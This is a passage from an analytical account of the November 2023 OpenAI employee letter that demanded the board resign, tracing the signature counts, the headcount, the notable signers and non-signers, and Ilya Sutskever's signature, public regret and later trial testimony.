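The lowest total, 490, comes from the opening of an early version of Wired's story. Slashdot's *Nearly 500 OpenAI Employees Threaten To Quit Unless Board Resigns* copied that opening. Kara Swisher's post had 505, so Wired had probably seen a slightly older copy of the letter.

The copies that newsrooms put online soon fell behind the real total. Silicon Republic noted that the published letter had 599 signatures when about 700 people had signed. A longer copy on DocumentCloud, where newsrooms post source documents, has 667 numbered lines filled by OpenAI employees and a blank line 668. The latest published version that Sherwood News found in 2024 had 702 names. Totals above 702 therefore depend on what journalists reported at the time, and outsiders have no list of names to check them against.

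Those later reports are consistent with a rising count. *700 of OpenAI's 770 Employees Threaten to Quit* (Quinn, 2023), posted at 12:41 p.m. San Francisco time, cited the New York Times for more than 700 signatures. Wired's *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns* had 738 by 2:10 p.m. (5:10 p.m. Eastern). Maginative's *OpenAI Employees Revolt, Demanding Board Resignation and Altman Reinstatement* has "over 737", presumably from about the same time. Axios later put the total at 745. The Irish Times, reprinting the Financial Times, gave 747 by the end of Monday, citing people with direct knowledge of the matter.

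The last exact figure is 749, which Wolfe (2023) reported in *OpenAI Basically Unionizes*, published in Reason magazine at 9:30 on Tuesday morning. Wolfe disclosed that her husband worked at OpenAI and had signed, which gave her a personal interest in the story but may also have helped her get an up-to-date number.

Good Morning America's *Hundreds of OpenAI workers threaten to leave after Sam Altman ousted* (2023) is dated Tuesday but gives "at least 725", fewer than Wired reported on Monday afternoon. The figure is most likely from an earlier count. None of these sources mentions anyone withdrawing a signature.

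| When (Eastern time) | Signatures | Headcount used | Share of 770 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday morning | 490 | Not given | 64% | Slashdot, from Wired |
| Monday morning | 505 | 700 | 66% | Engadget, from Swisher |
| Monday, time unknown | 599 | 770 | 78% | Silicon Republic |
| Undated copy | 667 | Not given | 87% | OpenAI employees |
| Monday, by 3:41 p.m. | More than 700 | 770 | At least 91% | Quinn, from the New York Times |
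| Undated copy | 702 | Not given | 91% | Sherwood News |
| Published Tuesday, probably an older count | At least 725 | About 770 | 94% | Good Morning America |
| Time unknown | "Over 737" | 770 | 96% | Maginative |
| Monday, 5:10 p.m. | 738 | About 770 | 96% | *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns* |
| Monday, time unknown | 745 | 770 | 97% | Axios |
| End of Monday | 747 | 770 | 97% | The Irish Times |
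| Tuesday, 9:30 a.m. | 749 | 770 | 97% | Wolfe |

About 500 people signed before or soon after the letter became public, and another 233 had signed by early afternoon on Monday in San Francisco. Only 11 more had signed by Tuesday morning. By then, anyone who had slept through Sunday night's events had had a full working day to catch up, so the list was close to complete.

OpenAI does not appear to have published a final total. Field wrote in 2026 that "more than 750" employees signed within days. That figure may include a few late signatures, or it may be 749 rounded up. After the two sides settled on Tuesday night, people had little reason to sign or keep counting.

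### 700 employees or 770

Swisher wrote that 505 of 700 employees had signed, or 72 percent of the staff, and Fortune used the same headcount. If the headcount was 770, the share was 66 percent, and reaching 72 percent would have taken about 50 more signatures.

Reports put OpenAI's total staff at either 700 or about 770. FOX Business and PYMNTS, which cited the Wall Street Journal, were already using "roughly 770" when the count of signatures stood at just over 500, so the difference was not due to hiring during the day. The 700 figure was probably rounded or out of date. It was too low in any case, because Wired's 738 signatures would have been 105 percent of the staff.

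The change in headcount makes old reports easy to misread. The figure 700 referred to OpenAI's total staff in morning reports and to the number of signatories by the afternoon. VentureBeat used it both ways in the same article.

Even the staff total of 770 is approximate. Reporters wrote "around", "roughly" and "approximately", and it isn't clear whether the figure included contractors or people who had just left. The organisers were in a position to know the exact number, since Diane Yoon, the vice president in charge of human resources, is 21st on the 667-name list. A staff list for that Monday would settle the matter, but none seems to be public.

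The uncertainty about OpenAI's headcount hardly affects the percentage of employees who signed. If OpenAI had 765 employees, 749 signatures would be 98 percent, and if it had 775, almost 97 percent. The uncertainty matters much more for the number who did not sign. Subtracting the signatures from the usual figure of 770 employees leaves 23 people at the end of Monday and 21 on Tuesday morning, but with a headcount of 765 or 775 the Tuesday figure would be 16 or 26. Nearly everyone signed, but these figures don't establish that exactly 21 people refused.

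### The names on the list

The DocumentCloud copy is a typed list without job titles, email addresses or handwritten signatures. The first 24 names are mostly those of executives and senior researchers. The rest are in roughly alphabetical order by first name, with some exceptions, such as one J among the Ys near the end. Someone evidently sorted the list, so the numbers beside the names don't indicate when people signed.

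Murati is number one on the list, and Field calls her "the very first signatory", but her position doesn't prove that she signed first. The list puts executives at the top regardless of when they signed. It would make sense to start with Murati, who was chief technology officer and had been interim chief executive until the night before.

Karen Hao also writes that Murati signed first, and may have learned this from someone who saw it happen. Murati's text to Kevin Scott about "our petition" is consistent with that account, but she could also have sent it if she had signed tenth or fiftieth. She was certainly an early supporter of the letter, and it is plausible that she signed first, but the published list can't confirm it.

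Sutskever's place on the list, 12th, doesn't reliably show when he signed either. The executives and the other employees all signed the same document, but VentureBeat described a letter "signed by twelve high-ranking employees" with the support of 505 staff. The writer may have been looking at a picture of the letter that ended after the twelfth name, Sutskever's.

Murati is followed by Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, and Jason Kwon, the executive whose legal opinion was central to the dispute over GPT-4 Turbo. Wojciech Zaremba, one of OpenAI's founders, is fourth, and John Schulman, another founder, is 13th. Alec Radford, who was lead author on the paper that introduced the first GPT model, is fifth. Bob McGrew, Mark Chen, Barret Zoph and Lilian Weng, all senior figures in research, are also in the top 14. Miles Brundage, who worked on AI policy and risks, is 17th.

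Anna Makanju, who was updating employees on the talks with the board on Monday night, is the sixth signatory listed. Staff therefore got their official news of the negotiations from someone who had signed one side's demands.

These names were arguably worse for the directors than the total number of signatures. The directors had just hired Shear to run the company, and on his first day the people he needed to help run it threatened to resign. Recruiting several hundred engineers would have been slow, but finding new heads of technology, operations and personnel at the same time, while also losing the research leadership, would have been nearly impossible.

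### Whether the signatures were genuine

The Associated Press warned that it could not confirm every signature. The list was typed, and anyone with access to the document could have edited it. No one seems to have audited the names afterwards.

At least two pairs among the list's 667 entries might each be one person under two forms of the same name, though they might equally well be four different people. If both pairs are duplicates, the share of employees who signed falls by about a quarter of a percentage point.

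Large-scale invention is much less likely. Hundreds of employees could read the list on Monday and would have noticed colleagues who did not exist, and anyone whose name had been added without permission could have complained. Wolfe vouched for one signature in print. In 2024, Sherwood News gave all 702 names to Live Data Technologies, which tracks job changes from public sources such as LinkedIn, and asked how many of these people had since moved to another employer. This was not a test of authenticity, but it would have been difficult if many of the names had been fictitious.

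Wolfe's total includes 47 more signatures than the 702 published names, and these cannot be checked in a similar way. Even if all 47 were mistaken, the letter would still have had the support of 91 percent of the staff.

### What a signature meant

Paul Graham, who co-founded Y Combinator and had once put Altman in charge of it, wrote on X, "If 95% doesn't count as a vote of no confidence ...", as Wolfe quotes him. Graham was hardly neutral about Altman, but the comparison is reasonable because the signatories argued mainly that the directors were unfit, and their first demand was that the directors resign.

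The signatures are weaker evidence of what employees really thought than a secret vote would have been, because each employee could see who had signed and, in a list sorted by name, easily spot who had not. The risk of signing also changed during the day. Someone who signed at three in the morning was joining a threat that might have come to nothing and left the signers exposed. The 740th signer took almost no risk and would have been conspicuous by staying off the list. The early signatures are therefore better evidence of strong feeling than the later ones, and when the count stood at 505, two thirds of the company had already signed.

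Aschenbrenner told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in a 2024 interview that he had not signed "despite pressure to do so", and Toner has said that many employees feared retaliation if they did not support Altman. But Scott had written that weekend of a "whole horde" of loyal employees, and Wolfe quotes an OpenAI employee who posts as Roon condemning "the total destructive power of a nonprofit board armed with good intentions". Probably some employees felt pressured and others supported Altman willingly, but no survey shows how many were in each group.

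Employees could only sign the whole letter or none of it, so a signature did not mean agreement with every sentence. Someone who only wanted the board to explain itself also had to demand Altman's return, and someone who wanted him back had to accuse the directors of negotiating in bad faith, even with no opinion on how they had negotiated. Murati, the company's second most prominent executive, signed despite her own complaints about Altman. In testimony that the Khaleej Times reported, she said he would tell one person one thing and another "completely the opposite". Plenty of less prominent employees may also have signed with such reservations.

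The letter said that its signatories "may choose" to leave, so the 749 signatures can't be counted as decisions to resign. By the autumn of 2024, about 40 of 702 signatories, or roughly 6 percent, had changed employers, a number Sherwood News called "surprisingly low". Altman returned within days, so this figure doesn't show how many would have left if he hadn't. It does suggest that most signatories were content to work at OpenAI after the crisis, and that their quarrel had been with the four directors rather than the company.

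### The people who did not sign

Some of the 21 people missing on Tuesday morning may have been unable to sign because they had already left OpenAI. If 770 was the headcount from before the dismissal, it included Altman and Brockman, as well as Pachocki, Mądry and Sidor, who had resigned on Friday. None of the five is on the 667-name list, so excluding them leaves 16 missing. Others may have been ill, on leave or travelling in the week of Thanksgiving, and a few may have preferred not to sign a public ultimatum.

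Using the published copies to identify the others who never signed is risky. The 702-name version omits 68 employees, but 47 more people had signed by the time of Wolfe's count. A person missing from that list was therefore about twice as likely to have signed later as never to have signed. Absence from the 599-name copy is even weaker evidence that someone never signed.

Leopold Aschenbrenner has said publicly that he did not sign. He worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how people could control AI systems more capable than themselves. When Patel suggested that he was one of about eight people who hadn't signed, he replied, "Not that many people." He thought the two most senior non-signers were "Andrej and Jan", meaning Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, and Jan Leike, who led the superalignment team with Sutskever. None of the three is on the list of 667 names.

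Patel's figure of eight was a guess, and Aschenbrenner did not give a figure of his own. Eight would be surprisingly few if it meant everyone who had refused, but it could be roughly right if about half of the remaining 16 were away or out of reach.

At least two of the best-known non-signatories agreed with the letter's first demand, that the board resign. Aschenbrenner thought the directors should go but objected to the text of the letter. Leike posted on X that Monday that the board should resign. Slightly more people may therefore have supported replacing the directors than signed the letter.

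Members of the superalignment team, which worked on the dangers of advanced AI, were split over the letter. Sutskever and Pavel Izmailov signed it. Aschenbrenner did not, and the reason he gave concerned corporate governance rather than AI safety. He objected that the letter did not call for an independent board.

Aschenbrenner mentioned his refusal while explaining why OpenAI had dismissed him in 2024. He said a company lawyer had asked him whether he and his team were loyal and what he had been doing "during the OpenAI board events". OpenAI told employees that it had fired him for leaking. He said this meant a document he had shared with three outside researchers, and that the company had also cited an earlier warning over a security memo he had sent to directors. He listed not signing the letter among the things that had put him at odds with the leadership, but did not claim that OpenAI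 had fired him for it.

By the time of the interview, Karpathy and Leike had also left OpenAI. Aschenbrenner did not say why either of them had not signed the letter. Leike's post shows that he did not want the directors to stay, so that was not his reason. Karpathy's reasons are unclear.

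## Ilya Sutskever's signature and public regret

Ilya Sutskever, one of the directors, signed the letter. Jan Leike, who led the superalignment team with him, wanted the directors to resign but did not sign it.

On Friday Sutskever told Altman that the board was firing him. By Monday morning Sutskever had signed a letter addressed to the four directors, including himself. The signatories told the directors that they were not competent to oversee OpenAI and that all of them had to resign. They also wrote that they could not work "for or with" people who lacked competence, judgement and care, which, taken literally, included Sutskever.

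The letter's first demand was that all four directors resign. Sutskever could have resigned immediately without anyone's permission, but he stayed on the board. Although this looks inconsistent with signing the letter, resigning would have done the other signatories little good, because it would have left D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner in sole charge of the decision about Altman.

By Monday, however, his vote counted for less. The dismissal would have failed if he had opposed it on Thursday, but once Altman and Brockman had lost their seats, the three independent directors were a majority of the remaining four and could outvote him. Publicly joining the staff was one of the few ways he had left to put pressure on his colleagues.

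### From the dismissal to the post

Sutskever had helped start the process he now condemned. Toner testified that the dismissal began partly when he approached her to confide his concerns about Altman, according to CBS News' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman takes stand in court bout with Elon Musk* (2026). He then wrote the memo for the independent directors, voted with them and told Altman of the decision.

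He was not a close ally of theirs, though. In his deposition of 1 October 2025, he said that before he raised his concerns with Toner, he had not dealt with her "too frequently" that year and had not seen much of McCauley either. He remembered an article Toner published in October 2023 as praising Anthropic, and thought it "not far from obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director to publish such a thing. He discussed with Altman whether she should leave the board, and supported the idea "at least at one point".

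A few weeks later, Sutskever and Toner both voted to remove Altman. Sutskever's ties to the other three directors were weaker than the unanimous vote suggests, though his earlier quarrel with Toner does not explain why he broke with her again.

Sutskever's part became public almost at once, because Brockman described the two video calls in his post on Friday evening. By Saturday Fortune (2023) was calling Sutskever "a key figure at the center of the turmoil". He may not have read any of this, since he testified at the trial on 11 May 2026 that he had avoided the internet for most of the weekend, Reuters reported. CTech's *Ilya Sutskever reveals $7 billion OpenAI fortune during trial* adds that he did so on purpose and at first did not know about the employee revolt.

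Sutskever cannot have been out of touch for long. He seems to have missed the posts and the press coverage, but not the argument inside the company. By his own account, he joined a call with Anthropic's leaders on the Saturday or Sunday to discuss a merger. He also attended the meeting where OpenAI's executives told the directors the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return. That meeting must have been before Monday morning, because the signatories quoted Toner's reply to the executives. On Sunday, Sutskever sent the staff the statement about Emmett Shear's appointment.

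Within hours of that statement, he publicly changed sides. Early on Monday he wrote on X, "I deeply regret my participation in the board's actions." He added that he had "never intended to harm OpenAI", that he loved everything "we've built together" and that he would do all he could "to reunite the company". Altman replied publicly with three red hearts. This was friendly, but Altman did not say he accepted an apology, and he had a practical reason to be gracious because he needed directors to change their minds.

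Wired reported that the letter came out shortly after Sutskever's post. *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman* (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2023), timestamped 7:45 a.m. San Francisco time, quotes from both, so both were public by then. The final text of the letter dates from after Nadella's announcement just before midnight, so Sutskever must have signed it within about eight hours of that announcement. It is unclear whether he signed before or after he posted.

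### What he took back

The post was short and emotional, and it is easy to read more into it than Sutskever wrote. He might have been doing any of four things:

- **Regretting a result:** wishing that the dismissal had turned out differently.
- **Apologising:** admitting that he had wronged someone.
- **Withdrawing the charge:** no longer maintaining that Altman had been less than candid with the board.
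- **Changing his vote:** supporting, as a director, Altman's return as chief executive.

A person can do any one of these without the others. He can apologise for how he fired a colleague and still think the colleague was dishonest, or vote to reinstate the colleague without any regret.

Sutskever plainly regretted the result. His remark that he had never intended to harm OpenAI implies that he thought it had been harmed. In his first sentence, he also regretted his own "participation". That word understates the role of the man who wrote the memo and made the call, and "the board's actions" distances him from the decision, but neither phrase is false.

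Sutskever did not write why he regretted taking part. He may have thought that the decision was wrong, that he and his colleagues carried it out badly, or that they failed to foresee the consequences. His later testimony supports the second and third explanations much better than the first. He told the lawyers in 2025 that the process had been "rushed" and admitted that he had misjudged the staff.

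Sutskever made that admission when OpenAI's lawyer read him two sentences from Keach Hagey's Wall Street Journal article. Hagey had written that Sutskever was "astounded" by the employees' reaction and had expected them "to cheer". He answered that he had not expected them to cheer, only that they would not feel strongly either way. He had not spoken to Hagey for the article.

Sutskever's correction makes his mistake a little worse. By his own account, he seems not to have considered how the staff would react, whereas if he had expected them to cheer, their support would at least have been one of his reasons to act. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of Hagey's reporting, describes directors who "failed to persuade executives and employees" that Altman had to go, and Sutskever, at least, does not seem to have expected them to need much persuading.

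The post is not clearly an apology. Sutskever did not write that he was sorry, and he did not mention Altman or Brockman. He did say that he meant no harm, but people say this both when they apologise and when they make excuses. He was most likely addressing his colleagues in general, the people with whom he had "built" OpenAI and whom he wanted to reunite.

Sutskever may have said more to the two men in private. According to Wired, a lawyer for OpenAI told the court that they had tried to repair the relationship, but that he had remained estranged from both.

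Sutskever's post neither withdrew nor mentioned the board's accusation that Altman had not been consistently candid. He could have written it while still believing everything in his memo. He could also have signed the letter while still believing the memo, because the letter did not defend Altman's honesty.

In the deposition he confirmed that the memo had been his view "at the time". The phrase came from the lawyer's question and leaves open what he thought by 2025. Later, after Sutskever had conceded that he knew only secondhand about the dispute over the safety review of GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's lawyer asked whether he had since learned facts that changed his view. He answered, "No." He accepted that he should have looked into the matter further, but did not concede that he had been wrong about it.

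At the trial, two and a half years after the post, he defended the decision more directly. He said he had supported firing Altman because an "environment where executives don't have the correct information" was not "conducive to reach any grand goal". Wired reported this under a headline saying that he stood by his role. There is no sign that he changed his mind between the post and the trial, which suggests that he did not mean the post to retract the accusation.

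Sutskever's sworn explanation was more ordinary than the speculation that he had seen some alarming technology. Musk had encouraged that idea in the week of Altman's return by suggesting that "something scared" Sutskever, a remark reported in Fortune's *Elon Musk warns ‘something scared’ OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever* (2023). Sutskever did write in the memo that Altman had created an environment "not conducive to the development of safe artificial general intelligence", as Piedmont Exedra (2026) quotes it, but he was complaining about how Altman treated his executives, not about a particular discovery.

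The phrase "reunite the company" in Sutskever's post on X suggests that he wanted Altman back, though he could also have meant keeping the staff together under somebody else. His signature is much clearer, because the letter demanded that the board reinstate Altman and Brockman. Neither the post nor the signature was a board vote, and Altman remained dismissed on Monday night.

Sutskever formally changed his position with the settlement, when he voted to reinstate Altman, according to Reuters and Piedmont Exedra. Piedmont Exedra dates the vote to five days after the dismissal, which would be Wednesday 22 November, while OpenAI dated the decision to the 21st. The two dates may well refer to the same vote, because the parties reached their deal late on Tuesday in California, when it was already Wednesday on the east coast.

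On Monday, Sutskever expressed regret and sided with the staff, and a day or two later he changed his vote. He did not clearly apologise to Altman or withdraw the charge against him. These positions are consistent, since he could want to stop the damage to the company and still believe the charge.

### The fear that OpenAI would collapse

Sutskever has given the same explanation for his reversal each time he has testified about it. The published transcript of his deposition ends before he gives it, but Heath printed another exchange from the same day. When a lawyer asked why he had withdrawn his support for the firing, Sutskever replied, "Because I thought that OpenAI would be destroyed."

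At the trial he used nearly the same words: "I felt that, had I not done this, the company would be destroyed" (Hemmadi, 2026, *Sutskever’s concerns about OpenAI collapse led to his turnaround on Altman*). By "this" he seems to have meant his support for Altman's return. CBS News reports that he gave the same reason for signing the letter.

Sutskever also said he had felt "a great deal of ownership of OpenAI", as if he had put his "life into it". Wired's reporters thought he seemed dejected about no longer being part of the company.

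It is less clear what Sutskever was describing that day as "a Hail Mary", the American football term for a long, desperate pass at the end of a game that will probably fail. Piedmont Exedra quotes the phrase in his answer to a question about why he had reversed himself. Observer's *Ilya Sutskever Sheds New Light on OpenAI’s Power Struggle in Musk-Altman Case* likewise applies it to his call for Altman's reinstatement. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* instead applies it to "the situation", in a sentence about his earlier worries over Altman's leadership, so a reader might think he meant the dismissal.

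The first reading is more likely, since two of the three reports support it and one of them includes the question he was answering. If it is right, Sutskever signed the letter as a last attempt to save the company, without much confidence that it would work, rather than because he had regained his confidence in Altman.

There are good reasons to believe him. His post on Monday morning, written three months before Musk first sued, already included the core of his explanation, that he did not want to harm OpenAI. The explanation is also partly unflattering, because it means he helped cause the danger he then tried to save the company from.

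Sutskever's fear that OpenAI would collapse explains why he wanted the crisis to end, but not why he supported Altman's return. The directors could have tried to end the crisis without Altman, since Shear had been in the job for only a few hours. Sutskever must also have accepted the executives' claim to the board that only Altman's return would save OpenAI. In the testimony that is public, he has not explained what convinced him.

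The Anthropic proposal, which Sutskever liked much less than the other directors did, may have contributed to his reversal. The talks had ended by Monday, but they had shown him what his colleagues were willing to consider if Altman stayed away. A merger under a competitor's leadership would have ended OpenAI as he knew it, even if everyone had kept their jobs. This is only an inference, because he testified about both the merger and his reversal but did not connect them.

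His later views about power might also help explain why he could accept Altman's return. In 2025 he told OpenAI's lawyer that whoever ends up in charge of AGI will most likely be "very good with the way of power", and compared the choice to "choosing between different politicians". He thought it very hard, though not impossible, for a saint to get the job. Someone who thinks this way can distrust a leader and still doubt that the next one would be better. But Sutskever prefaced the remark with "right now", so it is weak evidence of what he thought in November 2023.

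### The staff, the Brockmans and the money

Journalists and others have offered three further explanations for the reversal: the staff's reaction, personal appeals and Sutskever's own shares.

The staff's reaction is hardly a separate explanation, since a mass departure was the most obvious way OpenAI could have collapsed. Hemmadi writes that Sutskever supported Altman's reinstatement after Microsoft had offered to hire everyone and most of the employees had threatened to quit. That order of events is right for his vote but may not be right for his signature, since his place on the list does not show when he signed. If he signed early, he cannot have been responding to how many others had signed, and the executives' warnings and the mood in the office that night must have mattered more.

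The best-known personal appeal came from Greg Brockman's wife, Anna. The Wall Street Journal reported that week that she had cried and pleaded with Sutskever at OpenAI's offices to change his mind. He had officiated at the couple's wedding, and Greg Brockman later said the two men had been "joined at the hip" until the dismissal, according to Wired. Given these ties, her appeal probably moved him.

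But the story comes from press reports, not sworn testimony, and Sutskever did not mention it in any of the explanations quoted above. The appeal and the fear of collapse could also both have influenced him, since an appeal from a friend can make someone face a danger he already half believes in.

Money is the explanation for his signature that Sutskever has most directly denied. When Musk's lawyer asked in the deposition whether he had been worried about losing his equity in OpenAI, he said, "I was not concerned." But the lawyer had just directed his attention to the Saturday after the dismissal, and Sutskever did not publicly change sides until Monday. The lawyer then began to ask whether he had been concerned about his equity "at the time that", but withdrew the question before specifying the time. The public part of the deposition does not show whether Sutskever was worried about his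 shares on the night he signed.

Sutskever had a lot to lose. His lawyer told him not to give a figure for his holdings, but Heath worked out that his vested shares were worth about $4 billion, the difference between Lightcap's two prices for the staff's equity. The two prices also suggest that it was undecided whether Microsoft would buy him out along with everyone else. Heath thought Sutskever was probably OpenAI's largest individual shareholder at the time. This now looks doubtful, because Brockman told the court in 2026 that he held about $30 billion in OpenAI shares, more than four times Sutskever's stake.

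Sutskever may not have realised on Thursday that voting to dismiss Altman put those same shares at risk, since he expected no strong reaction from the staff. The vote is therefore weaker evidence in his defence than it seems. He also turned down $6 million a year from Google to join OpenAI, which suggests that he cared more about the work than the salary then, but is little evidence of how he would feel about losing $4 billion.

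The two motives are probably impossible to separate. If OpenAI had collapsed, Sutskever would have lost his life's work and most of his fortune at once, so he had the same reason to sign the letter whichever loss mattered more to him. He made his denial under oath, and nobody has produced a message or a witness to contradict it, so it deserves some weight, but only for the day it covers.

His shares also affect how much readers should trust his testimony. By his own account, they were worth about $5 billion in November 2025 and about $7 billion when he took the stand. He said in the deposition that he had received no legal bills and that OpenAI was probably paying them. At the trial, Musk's lawyers asked Judge Gonzalez Rogers to treat him as a hostile witness because of his financial interest, which would have let them question him more aggressively. She refused, but gave the lawyers on both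 sides extra leeway, citing his "unique position".

Sutskever's $7 billion stake in OpenAI gave him an obvious reason to describe himself as the company's rescuer. But much of his testimony was damaging to its chief executive, Sam Altman, and he gave it while OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public. This suggests that the share price was not his only concern.

Of these explanations, the fear of collapse has the best support. Sutskever has testified to it under oath twice, and it fits what he wrote at the time. He also testified that the staff's reaction surprised him, which helps to explain the fear. A financial motive remains possible because his sworn denial does not cover the day in question. Anna Brockman's appeal is a plausible explanation, but no sworn testimony supports it.

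### What happened to him afterwards

Sutskever lost his board seat in the settlement, as the letter he had signed demanded, but he did not immediately lose his job. In his message to employees on 29 November 2023, Altman wrote that he had "zero ill will" towards Sutskever and that they were discussing how Sutskever could continue his work at OpenAI.

Those discussions seem to have led to little. According to CTech's *Ilya Sutskever breaks silence on OpenAI departure*, Altman's return effectively sidelined him. He left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the superalignment team shortly afterwards. Two years later, he told the court that the team had been doing the most important work at the company "for the long term".

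When Musk's lawyer asked Sutskever why he had left, he said he had "a big new vision" that seemed to him a better fit for a new company. He did not mention the dismissal, the letter or Altman. His explanation may well be true, but a departing founder with billions of dollars in his old company's shares would be expected to say the same.

Sutskever announced the new company, Safe Superintelligence, in 2024, and it competes with OpenAI. He said its purpose was to do "a new and different kind of research" and did not elaborate. Investors last valued it at $32 billion, CTech reported in its account of the trial. In July 2026 the company got access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin computing platform, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026). By late August it had raised $7 billion and had offices in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv, and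 it might have been about to show its first product, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026).

Sutskever said in October 2025 that he had last spoken to Altman ten months or a year earlier, and to Brockman a few months before that.
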